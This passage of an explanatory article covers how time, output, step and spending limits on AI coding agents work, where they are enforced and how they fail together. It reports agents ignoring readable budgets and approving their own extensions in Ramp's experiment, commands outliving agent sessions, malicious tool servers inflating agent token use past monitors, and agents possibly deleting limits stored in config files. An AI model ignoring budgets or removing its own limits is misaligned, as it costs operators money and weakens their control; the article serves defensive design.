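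Child processes are a common reason that commands outlast their time limits. A shell command often starts other programs, which may start more, and killing the first process doesn't automatically kill the rest. In an earlier version of Codex, the timeout killed only the first process. A web development server started by that process kept the terminal open, so Codex hung despite its time limit. King's *Kill shell tool process groups on timeout* fixed this by starting each command in its own process group, which lets Codex kill the whole group at once. A process that moves itself out of the group can still keep running after the timeout.

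Processes can also keep running after the agent program exits. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found four test commands that had been running for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about one processor core. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that this was a known bug. A timer inside the agent program stops if the program crashes. Linux can signal a child process when its parent exits, but macOS and Windows have no equivalent, according to a comment in the source code of *zagens-cli 0.8.1*, a terminal program that runs shell commands.

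When a command reaches its timeout, Claude Code usually moves it to the background by design and the model goes on working, according to Anthropic. This lets a build finish if it needs three minutes instead of two, but the timeout then limits only how long the model waits. Claude Code still stops some commands at the timeout, including those that run `git`. In non-interactive mode, background commands end shortly after the run's final result. Operators who don't want commands to continue can turn background tasks off.

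Work on another machine is harder to stop. If an agent rents a cloud machine, the local command may only send the request. Killing that command then leaves the machine running, and the owner pays until someone or a provider limit shuts it down. The agent program needs a cleanup step that deletes what the run created, or the machine needs its own expiry time.

A time limit can also fire after the work is finished and paid for. In *Local agent shell tool call hangs indefinitely*, a user reported that a Cursor agent's command with a 30-second timeout still appeared to be running ten minutes later. The user's watchdog, a separate program that cancels a run after a long silence, then ended the run. Cursor's staff replied that the command and the rest of the turn had finished normally, and that Cursor had already charged for the tokens. They said the result never arrived because a network connection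 had dropped while idle. The command's timeout couldn't end the wait because the command had already finished. The staff recommended keeping the watchdog, because the run would otherwise have waited indefinitely, but checking for finished work before cancelling or starting again.

Finally, a restart may reset the clock. Docker keeps its budget counters in memory, so restarting the server gives a resumed session its full `max_time` again, even though the conversation and cost totals survive. A program that crashes and restarts every ten minutes could run indefinitely under a 15-minute limit. *Cost, Stall Protection & Health* describes a safer design in autoloop, which runs a coding agent in repeated iterations. autoloop saves the start time in a log and measures the limit from that time, even after it reloads the agent's context.

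### Time limits inside other time limits

A run usually has several time limits, one inside another. In an example from UK AISI, each command can take up to three minutes and the whole run up to 15, so one hung command can't use up all the run's time, but five could.

An inner limit can also extend past the end of the outer one. autoloop prevents this by cutting each iteration's timeout to the time left. If the whole loop may last L, an iteration may last c, and the loop has already run for e, the next iteration gets

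min(c, L − e).

In autoloop's example, the loop has a limit of five days and each iteration has a limit of two. If every iteration runs until its timeout, the first two take two days each, and autoloop shortens the third's timeout to the one day left. If autoloop checked the loop's limit only between iterations and didn't shorten the last timeout, an iteration that started just before the end of day five could run until almost the end of day seven. When the shortened timeout ends the run, autoloop records the loop's limit as the reason, so the operator knows which setting to change.

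A program that needs time to save its work should subtract that from the time left in the job before setting a command's time limit. Suppose a 20-minute job has been running for 15 minutes when the agent starts a command that may take ten. With one minute set aside for saving, the command should get four minutes. The agent program can calculate this only if it has access to the job's time limit, and often it doesn't, because a separate service enforces that limit.

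### Default values

| Program | What the limit covers | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | One command | 2 minutes; the model can request up to 10 |
| AgentMD | Whole run, elapsed time | 5 minutes |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Agent step | 20 minutes |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Other jobs | 360 minutes |
| Docker Agent | Working time | None |
| autoloop | Whole loop, elapsed time | None |

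GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents as automated jobs on GitHub Actions. The default 20-minute limit described in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* applies only to the agent step. An agent started from a custom job can run for six hours unless the operator sets a limit.

The same product's `stop-after` setting prevents new work from starting after a set time, but it doesn't stop a job that is already running, because GitHub checks the setting before the agent job begins. In GitHub's example, `stop-after` is two hours and the job's timeout is 60 minutes, so a job that starts at one hour and 59 minutes can continue until almost the three-hour mark.

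Operators can also set a limit they didn't intend. In Claude Code, the longest timeout the model can request is the larger of the default and the maximum, so lowering only the maximum to one minute leaves the limit at the two-minute default. Before version 2.1.211, writing a million milliseconds as `1e6` could set a timeout to 1 millisecond without any warning. In autoloop and GNU's `timeout`, a value of zero turns the limit off.

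## Output and step limits: what they bound and what they leave open

An agent can produce a lot in a few minutes, so a time limit does little to restrict its output. Responses, captured text and repository changes each need their own limit, because an agent that writes short responses can still print very long logs or open dozens of pull requests. A step limit restricts all three only indirectly.

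### The length of a response

Model providers let the caller set a maximum number of tokens for each response. A response that reaches the limit stops, sometimes partway through a file or a tool request that the agent program then can't carry out. The model usually tries again on the next turn, with the full token limit available again.

If the ceiling is M tokens per response and the run takes n turns, the run can produce up to n·M tokens, so the ceiling bounds the total only if something else bounds n. With a ceiling of 16,000 tokens, 50 turns can produce 800,000 tokens, which cost $12 at $15 per million (five times the input price used so far). Each response also stays in the context, so later turns resend a total of 19.6 million tokens of earlier responses, which adds $58.80 without caching.

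The ceiling is still useful because it stops a model that has started repeating itself within one response, and OpenAI's spending controller uses it as the maximum when reserving money before a call. Bounding the total requires a cumulative limit, which is easy to confuse with the ceiling because Docker uses `max_tokens` for a limit on the whole run, while many model APIs use the same name for the ceiling on one response. An operator who copied 16,000 from an API setting into a Docker budget would limit the whole run to the length of one long response. Even a framework's developers can set a cumulative limit too low. Khan lists a multi-agent example in Pydantic AI's documentation that fails on its own default token limit.

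### Text captured from commands

A command's output also stays in the context. Suppose a test run prints 100,000 tokens and the agent continues for 100 more turns. Those turns send 10 million tokens of old test output, which cost about $30 at $3 per million, or about $3.35 if the cache works every time. If the agent finished after five turns instead of 100, the same output would cost $1.50 without caching. A limit on the length of the model's responses doesn't reduce this cost, because the model didn't write the text.

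Many agent programs therefore truncate captured text. Architect CLI, a command-line coding agent, keeps 200 lines by default, drawn from the beginning and the end, according to its *Security Model*. At 80 characters a line and four characters a token, 200 lines are about 4,000 tokens, which cost $1.20 over the same 100 turns instead of $30.

A limit on the number of lines doesn't work if the lines are very long. Base64, a common way to write a binary file as text, uses four characters for every three bytes and often puts them all on one line. A 3-megabyte screenshot becomes four million characters, or roughly a million tokens. In one case Khan catalogues, a single base64-encoded image overflowed the context 31-fold. Providers normally reject a prompt that doesn't fit, so such a large overflow is more likely to break a run than to produce a huge bill, unless the program keeps resending it.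 A limit in bytes or tokens would cut the text, but the remaining fragment would be useless as an image, so it's better to keep encoded files out of the text.

Which part of the output to keep depends on the command. Compilers often print the decisive error first and then the errors it causes, while test runners usually print a summary at the end. Keeping both ends suits these two cases but loses the middle. Suppose a test log has 3,000 lines and the failed assertion is on line 1,400. If the program keeps 100 lines from each end, those lines will show that a test failed but not why. The model may run the tests again, get a log with the same gap, and begin a retry loop caused by the output limit.

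The program can reduce this risk by stating how many lines it removed and saving the full text to a file that the model can search. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a similar use of files in GitHub Agentic Workflows, where an agent can attach a report to an issue by giving the file's path. Another process reads the file, so the report never has to enter the conversation.

Khan quotes a maintainer of smolagents, another agent framework, who decided against truncating output because it "would introduce silent errors". This is a good objection if the truncation leaves no trace, but a visible note about the missing lines answers much of it. Without truncation, the output of one careless command can fill the context.

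An output limit also has to cover every way text reaches a model. In one of Khan's cases, a token limiter in the Mastra framework did not run on every pass through the loop, so the context could grow between checks. In another Mastra case, a single call to an "observer" model, which processes a record of the agent's work, took in up to 2 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, the input would cost up to $6, and a counter of the agent's own turns might not include the call.

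### Changes written to a repository

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent has read-only access and records requests for changes, such as opening an issue. A separate job with write permission checks the requests against the operator's limits and carries out the ones that pass. These limits are hard because the job checks requests before carrying them out.

| Type of change | Default limit per run |
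| --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 1 |
| Files changed in one pull request | 100 |
| Size of a patch | 4,096 KB |
| New issues | 1 |
| Comments | 1 |
| Labels added | 5 calls, with up to 10 labels each |
| Other workflows started | 3 |
| Copilot coding agents assigned | 1 |
| Code-scanning alerts | Unlimited |

A patch is a file that lists the changed lines. If it touches too many files, the job rejects the whole pull request, and the error message gives the file count and the setting to raise, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. This is sensible because applying half a change could leave the code broken. The failure also cancels the run's remaining requests, such as comments. The agent has finished by then, so the limit protects the repository but saves no money. GitHub lets an administrator or maintainer replay the recorded requests after a failed job, so the agent's work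 needn't be wasted.

The default limits are generous for ordinary code. At 40 bytes a line, 4,096 KB is more than 100,000 lines, and even the 512 KB in one of GitHub's examples allows about 13,000. The illustrative run from the first section, which changed 400 lines in 12 files, would use 12% of the default file limit and less than 1% of the default size limit. The defaults will catch an agent that commits a folder of downloaded libraries, but probably not one that has misread its task.

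A small change to a sensitive file could do more harm than a large change elsewhere. By default, GitHub refuses patches that alter package manifests (the lists of libraries a project installs), agent instruction files or security settings.

The limits also apply to each run separately, so a workflow that runs every hour with a limit of one issue can open 24 issues a day. GitHub offers settings that close a workflow's older issues or drop new ones with duplicate titles.

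Limits on starting other agents matter most, because those agents can start more. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. After five rounds there would be 364 agents, including the first. With a limit of one, each round adds one agent, though the chain could still continue indefinitely. GitHub's default limit for assigning Copilot agents is one. Its default for starting workflows is now three, which would allow the growth in the example if the workflows can start one another. A five-second delay between starts and a rule that each AI engine runs one agent job at a time would slow this growth. An operator can also require a person to approve each start.

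### What counts as a step

Agent programs may count turns, model calls or tool calls. Anthropic's example from the first section has four model calls but five tool calls, because the model requested two files in one call and both an edit and a test run in a later one. A limit of four model calls would let the agent finish, but a limit of four tool calls would stop it after the edit, before the test that would show whether the edit worked.

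LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* counts model calls in a session and offers a separate dollar limit. Architect CLI counts passes through the loop and allows 50 for the agent that writes code, 20 for planning or reviewing, and 15 for its "resume" agent.

The price of a step varies, whichever unit the program counts as a step. In the running example, where the context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn, the input costs 6 cents for the first turn and 35 cents for the fiftieth. The 50 turns together cost $10.35 without caching. If the context started at 200,000 tokens, they would cost $37.35. The price also depends on the model. In Khan's tests, a five-step limit let spending on one model reach nearly 14 times the dollar limit.

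A step limit bounds the bill if something also bounds the size of each step. Architect CLI stops the loop when the context gets too full, and its default context size is 80,000 tokens. Fifty steps of that size send 4 million tokens and cost $12. In a million-token window with no such limit, 50 steps could send 50 million tokens and cost $150. Both figures exclude the cost of output and of background calls that the step counter doesn't include.

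OpenHands, the open-source coding agent formerly called OpenDevin, already had an iteration limit when it added cost limits in 2026. In June, it added an optional cost limit for each benchmark task, after its condenser, which compacts long conversations, had been invalidating the prompt cache. Invalidating the cache makes each iteration more expensive without adding any iterations, so a limit of 200 steps allows both the $15 run and the $164 run from the earlier caching example.

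The developers called the new spending limit defence in depth and said it didn't fix the cache. When a task exceeds the limit, it pauses, and the benchmark submits whatever patch exists at that point. This works for a benchmark because the patch is then scored, but in ordinary use someone would need to check whether the work was finished.

Another 2026 change at OpenHands adds `max_budget_per_run`, which limits the cost of a run in its software development kit. The setting is off by default, so it doesn't protect existing users until they set a limit.

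Programs also differ in what they do when a run is cut short. When a user interrupts Architect CLI, it finishes the current step and can make one more model call, without tools, to write a summary. That call costs money, but the summary gives the next person a starting point. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK as saying "We don't have anything amazing here right now" about how it handles a run that exceeds its turn limit.

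### Sub-agents with their own counters

Separate step counters multiply the total just as separate cost limits do. Suppose a parent may take 50 steps and starts one sub-agent at each step, and each sub-agent may take 20 steps. The run can then take 1,050 steps without any agent exceeding its limit. With the same starting context and growth as before, each sub-agent costs $2.34 of input, so 50 of them add $117 to the parent's $10.35. If the parent can start four sub-agents in one response, the total rises to 4,050 steps.

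Architect CLI cuts each sub-agent's summary to 1,000 characters, about 250 tokens, so fifty summaries add only about 12,500 tokens to the parent's context. This limit keeps the parent cheap to run, but it does not reduce what the sub-agents cost before they write their summaries.

A shared counter fixes the problem more directly. LiteLLM counts calls by a session identifier sent with each request, so a parent and its sub-agents could share one allowance by sending the same identifier. An operator can also forbid sub-agents from starting more sub-agents, which at least keeps the total from multiplying again at each level.

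A sub-agent that runs out of steps also needs to report this to its parent. In OpenHands, a sub-agent that reached its iteration limit used to stop without reporting it, so the parent could treat unfinished work as complete. Since the 2026 change, OpenHands has sent the parent a task error when a sub-agent reaches its iteration or cost limit. But the parent may respond by starting a replacement with a full new allowance, so the run still needs an overall limit.

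### Tools that inflate an agent's consumption

A malicious tool can exploit an agent whose limits apply to each response but not to the whole run. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers whose replies led agents to make repeated, lengthy tool calls before the servers returned the correct result. They tested six models on two sets of tasks, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response.

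On one set, Llama 3.3 70B normally wrote 260 tokens per task. With the malicious servers it averaged 81,830, about as much as five full-length responses. It made the lengthy tool calls and still completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%, so checking only the final answers would have revealed little. Zhou and colleagues also found that standard prompt filters and output monitors seldom detected the attack.

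The largest increase was 658-fold, on Mistral Large, from only 87 tokens to 57,255 under attack. At $15 per million tokens, that output would cost 86 cents, so a $10 limit wouldn't stop a single attack of this size. The researchers used a simulator and tasks that normally needed one tool, so the multiples may not carry over to coding agents, which use far more tokens to begin with. However, their main cost measure counted only output. For a coding agent with 200,000 tokens of context, re-reading that context would also cost up to 60 cents at every extra turn.

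Lowering the response ceiling would make each extra response cheaper, but the tool could trigger more of them. A cumulative token limit stops the attack however many responses it is spread across, and a cap on calls to any one tool should stop it earlier. That cap would have to be high for a coding agent, which may legitimately run the tests dozens of times.

### Actions that stopping a run doesn't undo

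A limit may not stop a run until some of its actions have taken effect. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* notes that one response can request several tool calls. If a response asks the agent to send an email, confirm a booking and close a support ticket, all three can happen before the next budget check.

The number of tokens an action uses is also a poor guide to its consequences. The post compares a 100-token request that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that uses no tools and changes nothing. A coding agent can publish a package or alter a production database with similarly few tokens. Edits to local files are usually easy to reverse with version control, but withdrawing a package doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

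tianpan.co proposes a second budget for actions, weighted by how hard they are to undo. Searches in a sandbox would be free, messages to customers would be expensive, and permanent deletions would belong to a "one-way" class. An agent that had used 80% of its token budget couldn't send an external email, but one at 99% could still run a sandboxed search. The post has no data on how well this works, and linking the email to token use seems arbitrary, because an unwanted email does the same harm at 10% of the budget. It would be simpler to cap the number of irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

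Delaying the actions also helps. GitHub's separate job makes its changes after the agent has finished, so cancelling a run before then can leave the repository untouched. This covers only changes that go through that job, and an agent with network access and a password for another service could still act on that service directly.

GitHub's job doesn't roll back successful changes when a later one fails. If it creates an issue and then fails to attach a file, the issue stays, and GitHub reports how many attachments worked. An agent can make one request depend on another, so that a comment announcing an update appears only if the update succeeded, but this doesn't undo changes already made. An operator who restarts a stopped run therefore needs a record of what the run has already done, or the agent may send the same message or open the same pull request twice.

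## Where limits are enforced, and when two limits fail together

A five-dollar limit can be a sentence in the prompt, a check in the agent program, a check at a gateway, or a setting on the billing account. A limit enforced farther from the model keeps working through more faults than one enforced close to it, but it usually takes effect later and is based on less information about what the run is doing.

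| Place | What it can count | How soon it acts | Faults it survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Only what the prompt tells the model | If and when the model responds | Few, since it relies on the model's judgement |
| Agent program | Turns, tool calls, tokens and time in its own process | Before or after each call | Bad decisions by the model |
| Gateway | Model calls that pass through it | Before the next call | A crash or counting error in the agent program |
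| Provider or cloud account | Usage billed to the account or project | Within minutes, or after a day or more | Most faults in software the operator runs |

### Instructions to the model

Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, a blog post written with help from a language model, gives the example of an agent that checks 300 invoices overnight against a supplier's website. When the website starts returning errors, the agent retries about forty times per invoice, and the night's bill is eleven times the usual. As a first fix, the team adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to stop after three failed attempts with any tool. The post calls this line a request because the model may not count a slightly different error towards the three.

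OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" doesn't add an approval step, so Codex can keep using available credits.

In a 2026 experiment, Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested whether coding agents respond to a budget they can read. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from real open-source projects. The agent program was deliberately minimal, with a command line as its only tool, and each task started with 50,000 tokens. At every turn, the prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task.

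In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of turns barely changed. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, but this made no visible difference either. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more budget, the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

Ramp next stopped the agent at its limit and made it decide whether to continue. The agent approved its own extension 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented approval and denial neutrally. The high approval rates may be reasonable, because the agent had been told to finish the task and a denial left it unfinished. The 18-point gap is more worrying, since only the wording of the question had changed.

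Ramp also gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. It received the task and a summary of the agent's activity, but not the agent's opinion of its own work. Approving earned one point if the task then succeeded and nothing if it failed. Denying earned half a point either way, so the controller should approve only if success was more likely than not. The test used 100 runs that had reached their limit, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. In some trials, the prompt included a correct or incorrect recommendation from a colleague.

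| Controller | Accuracy without advice | With wrong advice | With correct advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

Guessing would score 50%, and with 100 runs the standard error is about five points, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. When Ramp supplied each task's actual probability of success, all six models scored 100%, so they could do the arithmetic but couldn't judge from the workspace whether the agent was close to finishing. Most of them also followed bad advice. A controller that read the agent's own progress notes could probably be misled in the same way.

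Ramp sells spend-management software, so its conclusion that spend control belongs outside the agent suits its business. It mentions further robustness checks but doesn't give their results. It also says four of the six controllers approved almost every request, but its accuracy figures imply that those four approved between 53% and 59% of requests. Ramp doesn't report how accurate the agent's own decisions were, so the experiment can't show that a separate model decides better than the agent.

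The result on advisory budgets is more convincing because it rests on thousands of turns in which the budget had no visible effect. The only part of Ramp's budget that reliably affected the run was the code that stopped it at 50,000 tokens. The result suggests that the reminders Codex sends as its rollout budget runs down will do little by themselves, although Ramp used a different agent program and newer models may respond differently.

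### The agent program

The agent program has the most information about a run, so it can stop the run for reasons no outside service could detect, such as the same test failing twenty times in a row. It's also usually the only one of the four that can kill a hung command.

Operators can use more of this if they write the loop themselves. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore provides a ready-made loop, which according to Barking Iguana allows 75 cycles and one hour by default, with no token limit unless the operator sets one. The invoice agent's forty retries would fit within the 75 cycles. Operators can add code that approves or blocks each tool call, but that code receives only the details of the call, not the cycle number or the amount spent. An operator who writes the loop can check both between turns, but must also build and maintain it.

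The program also has usage figures only for its own process. Microsoft found this while testing TokenOps, its system for limiting the cost of a run. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes under one $2 limit. Each kept its own in-memory counter, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger. A coding agent with a command line could cause the same problem by starting a second agent as an ordinary command, because the first agent's program wouldn't receive the second agent's usage figures.

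### A gateway

A gateway handles model calls from many programs, so it keeps its count when one of them crashes or restarts. It can refuse the next call even if the agent program's own limit is broken, but it can't stop a hung command or a rented machine. It also misses any call that goes straight to the provider, so an operator who relies on a gateway shouldn't leave a provider key where the agent can read it.

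Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway for companies whose developers share one set of credentials. An administrator can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. Before each request, the gateway looks up the developer's total in a database and refuses the request if the total has passed a cap. It adds the cost of a call only after the response, so several simultaneous calls can exceed the cap, as they can when the limit is in the agent program. A cap set for a whole organisation applies to each developer separately, so a $500 monthly cap allows 100 developers to spend a total of $50,000 a month.

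Anthropic's gateway can still estimate spending when some data is missing. If it can't identify a model, it charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If a client disconnects before the usage figures arrive, the gateway estimates the output from the length of the text it has sent. But if the database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway fails open by default, letting the request through. Anthropic chose this default so that a database outage wouldn't stop everyone's work, but a company running agents overnight should probably switch to the fail-closed setting.

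Microsoft's main criticism of gateways is that most count spending by API key, the password a program uses to call a model. A single run may use several keys or providers, and several runs may share a key. A gateway that limits a key to $100 therefore can't distinguish fifty good runs from one bad run that spent the same amount. LiteLLM avoids this problem by using a session identifier, and it can refuse requests without one. But the agent program still has to send the right identifier. If a faulty program generated a new one for every call, each call would start with a full allowance.

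TokenOps instead puts a wrapper around each model call and attaches a run identifier that stays with the work as it moves between processes. In Microsoft's test of 27 trials, average spending fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the limit rose from 67% to 96%. The test compared TokenOps with no limits at all, so it doesn't show that TokenOps works better than an ordinary gateway. By default, the wrapper reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one after each call, which avoids a network delay but lets parallel agents overshoot the limit somewhat.

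### The provider or cloud account

The provider of a model or cloud service can count everything it bills, whichever program made the request. An account limit therefore still works when the agent program has crashed, someone has bypassed the gateway, or a thief is using a stolen key. It may also cover costs that the other limits leave out, such as web hosting.

The two largest changes in 2026 came from cloud companies. Google Cloud released spend caps in public preview in July, after a private preview that McMullin and Gupta (2026) announced in April. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. When estimated spending passes the cap, Google pauses new use of that service but lets requests in progress finish. Only four services are eligible, including the Gemini API. Ordinary virtual machines aren't, so a forgotten machine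 of the kind described earlier would keep running.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced monthly spending limits in September, initially for a small number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it, and permanently deletes its data if the owner does nothing for 90 days. The lowest limit allowed is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher, so it is hard to set a tight limit on a project that is already busy. Optional controls act before the limit is reached. The first blocks new resources about seven days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit. Those forecasts will be little help against an agent that spends a month's allowance overnight.

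AWS and Google both had some automatic stops before these limits. AWS released an add-on in 2024 that acts when spending reaches 90% of a budget, and Google added project caps to its tool for Gemini developers in March 2026, as PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports. The new limits are easier to set up because they're part of the normal billing pages.

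If agents spend r dollars a minute and the limit takes effect d minutes late, the overshoot is about r·d dollars. If the 20 agents from the earlier example each make a 60-cent call every 30 seconds, they spend $24 a minute in total. A five-minute delay would then cost $120, and a full day's delay would cost $34,560. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. For services without fast estimates, Google's cap depends on actual billing data, which usually takes up to a day to appear and sometimes longer. Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real maximum and charges the customer for any overshoot.

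A monthly limit can sometimes stop a runaway, since some account limits now act within minutes and a runaway can last for hours. Microsoft disagrees, on the grounds that the limit acts on a total that nobody has until the run is over. But a monthly limit is far too large for a single run. A project that makes 30 runs a month at $15 each needs a limit of at least $450, so one bad run early in the month could spend thirty times the normal amount. The limit would then block the project's other work until someone raised it or the month ended. Giving unattended agents their own project with a small limit reduces both the possible overspending and the disruption to other work.

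Some providers offer spending alerts and limits on the same page, which makes them easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert only sends a notification, and a limit rejects requests only if the operator has turned on a separate hard enforcement setting. These controls can also change without the operator noticing. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer wrote that the limit settings had disappeared and that a project had spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap. Other users disagreed about whether the old caps had been hard limits.

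Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services that charge by usage should stop at a fixed monthly amount unless the customer opts out. Warning emails aren't enough, he writes, because a service can spend thousands of dollars while its owner is asleep. He acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail over a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

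That is probably true of personal projects and experiments, but less clearly true of a shop or a hospital. AWS recommends its limits mainly for learning and testing, and for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable. A hard limit can also take effect too early. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that Google had blocked every request for more than eight days for exceeding the monthly cap, although the account had used only about $250 of an expected $2,000. Willison's default still seems right for unattended coding agents, because stopping one seldom harms anyone.

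### Automatic top-ups

A prepaid balance limits spending because requests fail when the credit runs out. Automatic top-ups remove this limit by buying more credit whenever the balance is low.

In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), Albergotti, a journalist at the news site Semafor, describes asking Codex to revive an old project before he went travelling. He had never limited automatic top-ups on his OpenAI account. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly on a computer he wasn't checking. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. The nearly 100 top-ups came to just under $500, which OpenAI didn't refund. Each charge was small enough to look like ordinary use, and the balance never stayed at zero long enough to end the loop.

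OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing?* says that prepaid billing has automatic recharge on by default, and that a monthly maximum for recharges is optional. A customer who starts with $20 and allows $30 of recharges a month can spend about $50 in the first month, plus any credit they buy manually. They can spend slightly more if OpenAI cuts off access late, which may leave the balance negative. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* says that leaving the monthly limit empty allows unlimited purchases.

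A maximum also has to cover every way of buying credit. In *Enabling auto-reload on an API key has silently enabled uncapped auto-reload*, a customer who had set a $30 monthly maximum for API credit reported $192.24 of charges in two days. The customer then found that automatic reload with no maximum was on in a separate ChatGPT account setting. Someone replied on the forum that the likely cause was a bug, since fixed, that could turn the setting on without the user noticing. For an unattended agent, the safest arrangement is a prepaid balance with every kind of top-up turned off.

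### What two limits share

Two limits are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. A practical way to judge this is to list what both depend on.

| What the limits share | One fault that affects both | A limit that should still work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | The agent program crashes and leaves a command running | A time limit on the machine or job |
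| Usage meter | The provider's responses leave out token counts | A step limit or a time limit |
| Price table | A model's price is out of date | A token limit, or a limit based on the provider's bill |
| Configuration file | The program loads the wrong file | An account limit set on the provider's website |
| Author | The author assumes every call reports its usage | A limit that doesn't need usage figures |

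Two limits enforced in different places can still fail together. An agent program and a gateway may run on separate machines but read the same usage figures from the provider's response. If the provider underreports usage by half, both cost limits let the run spend twice as much. A step limit in the agent program depends less on these figures than the program's cost limit does, but both would fail if the program crashed.

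Anthropic's gateway server, for example, is a version of Claude Code and normally prices calls from Claude Code's cost table. Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, costs more for very long prompts, but the gateway has applied the higher rate only since version 2.1.293. If a company had updated neither its gateway nor its developers' machines, both the gateway's cap and Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd` would probably have undercounted the cost of the same calls. Administrators can avoid this shared fault by entering their own prices at the gateway and keeping them up to date.

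LiteLLM's limits on calls and dollars per session depend on the same session identifier, and by default both counters expire after an hour. If the hour starts with the first call, a run with a $5 limit could spend $5 an hour all night without exceeding it. The two limits count different things, as a layered design should, but the call limit wouldn't help here because its counter would reset at about the same time.

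Storing limits in configuration files is especially risky with coding agents, because their job is to edit files. If the limits on cost, time and steps are all in one file in the repository, an agent could remove all three while tidying up the project, and the next run would start without them. An operator can also remove a limit by mistake. OpenAI warns that "No limit" has two meanings in its business settings. For a group of users, it means the workspace's default limit applies, but for the workspace's extra spending, it means there is no cap. An administrator who knew only the first meaning could easily remove the only real limit.

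### How much a shared fault matters

Suppose each of two limits has a probability p = 0.01 of failing when a run needs it. If they are independent, both fail with probability

p² = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 runaway runs. Now suppose that a fraction β of each limit's failures comes from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. The probability that both fail is approximately

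βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two independent failures at the same time. With β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the figure for independent limits, even though only one failure in ten comes from the shared cause. If one limit has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11% rather than 1%.

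When β is larger than p, most of the risk of a double failure comes from the shared cause, so making each limit more reliable helps less than it would if the limits were independent. Halving p to 0.005 cuts the probability of a double failure by about half, whereas with independent limits it would fall to a quarter. A third limit with the same shared cause adds almost no protection. The probability that all three fail is still 0.001, compared with one in a million for three independent limits. Replacing the second limit with one that has β = 0.01 reduces the probability of a double failure to about 0.0002.

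The values of p and β here are only examples, and the model treats failures as random, though many failures of limits aren't. A limit that the program never applies fails on every run until someone fixes it, so its p is better understood as the chance that an operator has unknowingly set up a broken limit. In that case, the table of shared parts is more useful than the formula, because an operator can use it to find the fault before a runaway happens.

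### Separate authors

Having different people write the two limits might help avoid shared mistakes. Engineers have tried this with whole programs, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The method works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a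 million more tests and compared the results with a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with as many as eight failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, as quoted by Ganssle, a writer on embedded software. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar, so people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if the problem has one hard part.

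Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same result with programs written by coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they had five agent programs, using 23 models, implement the original specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting versions, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

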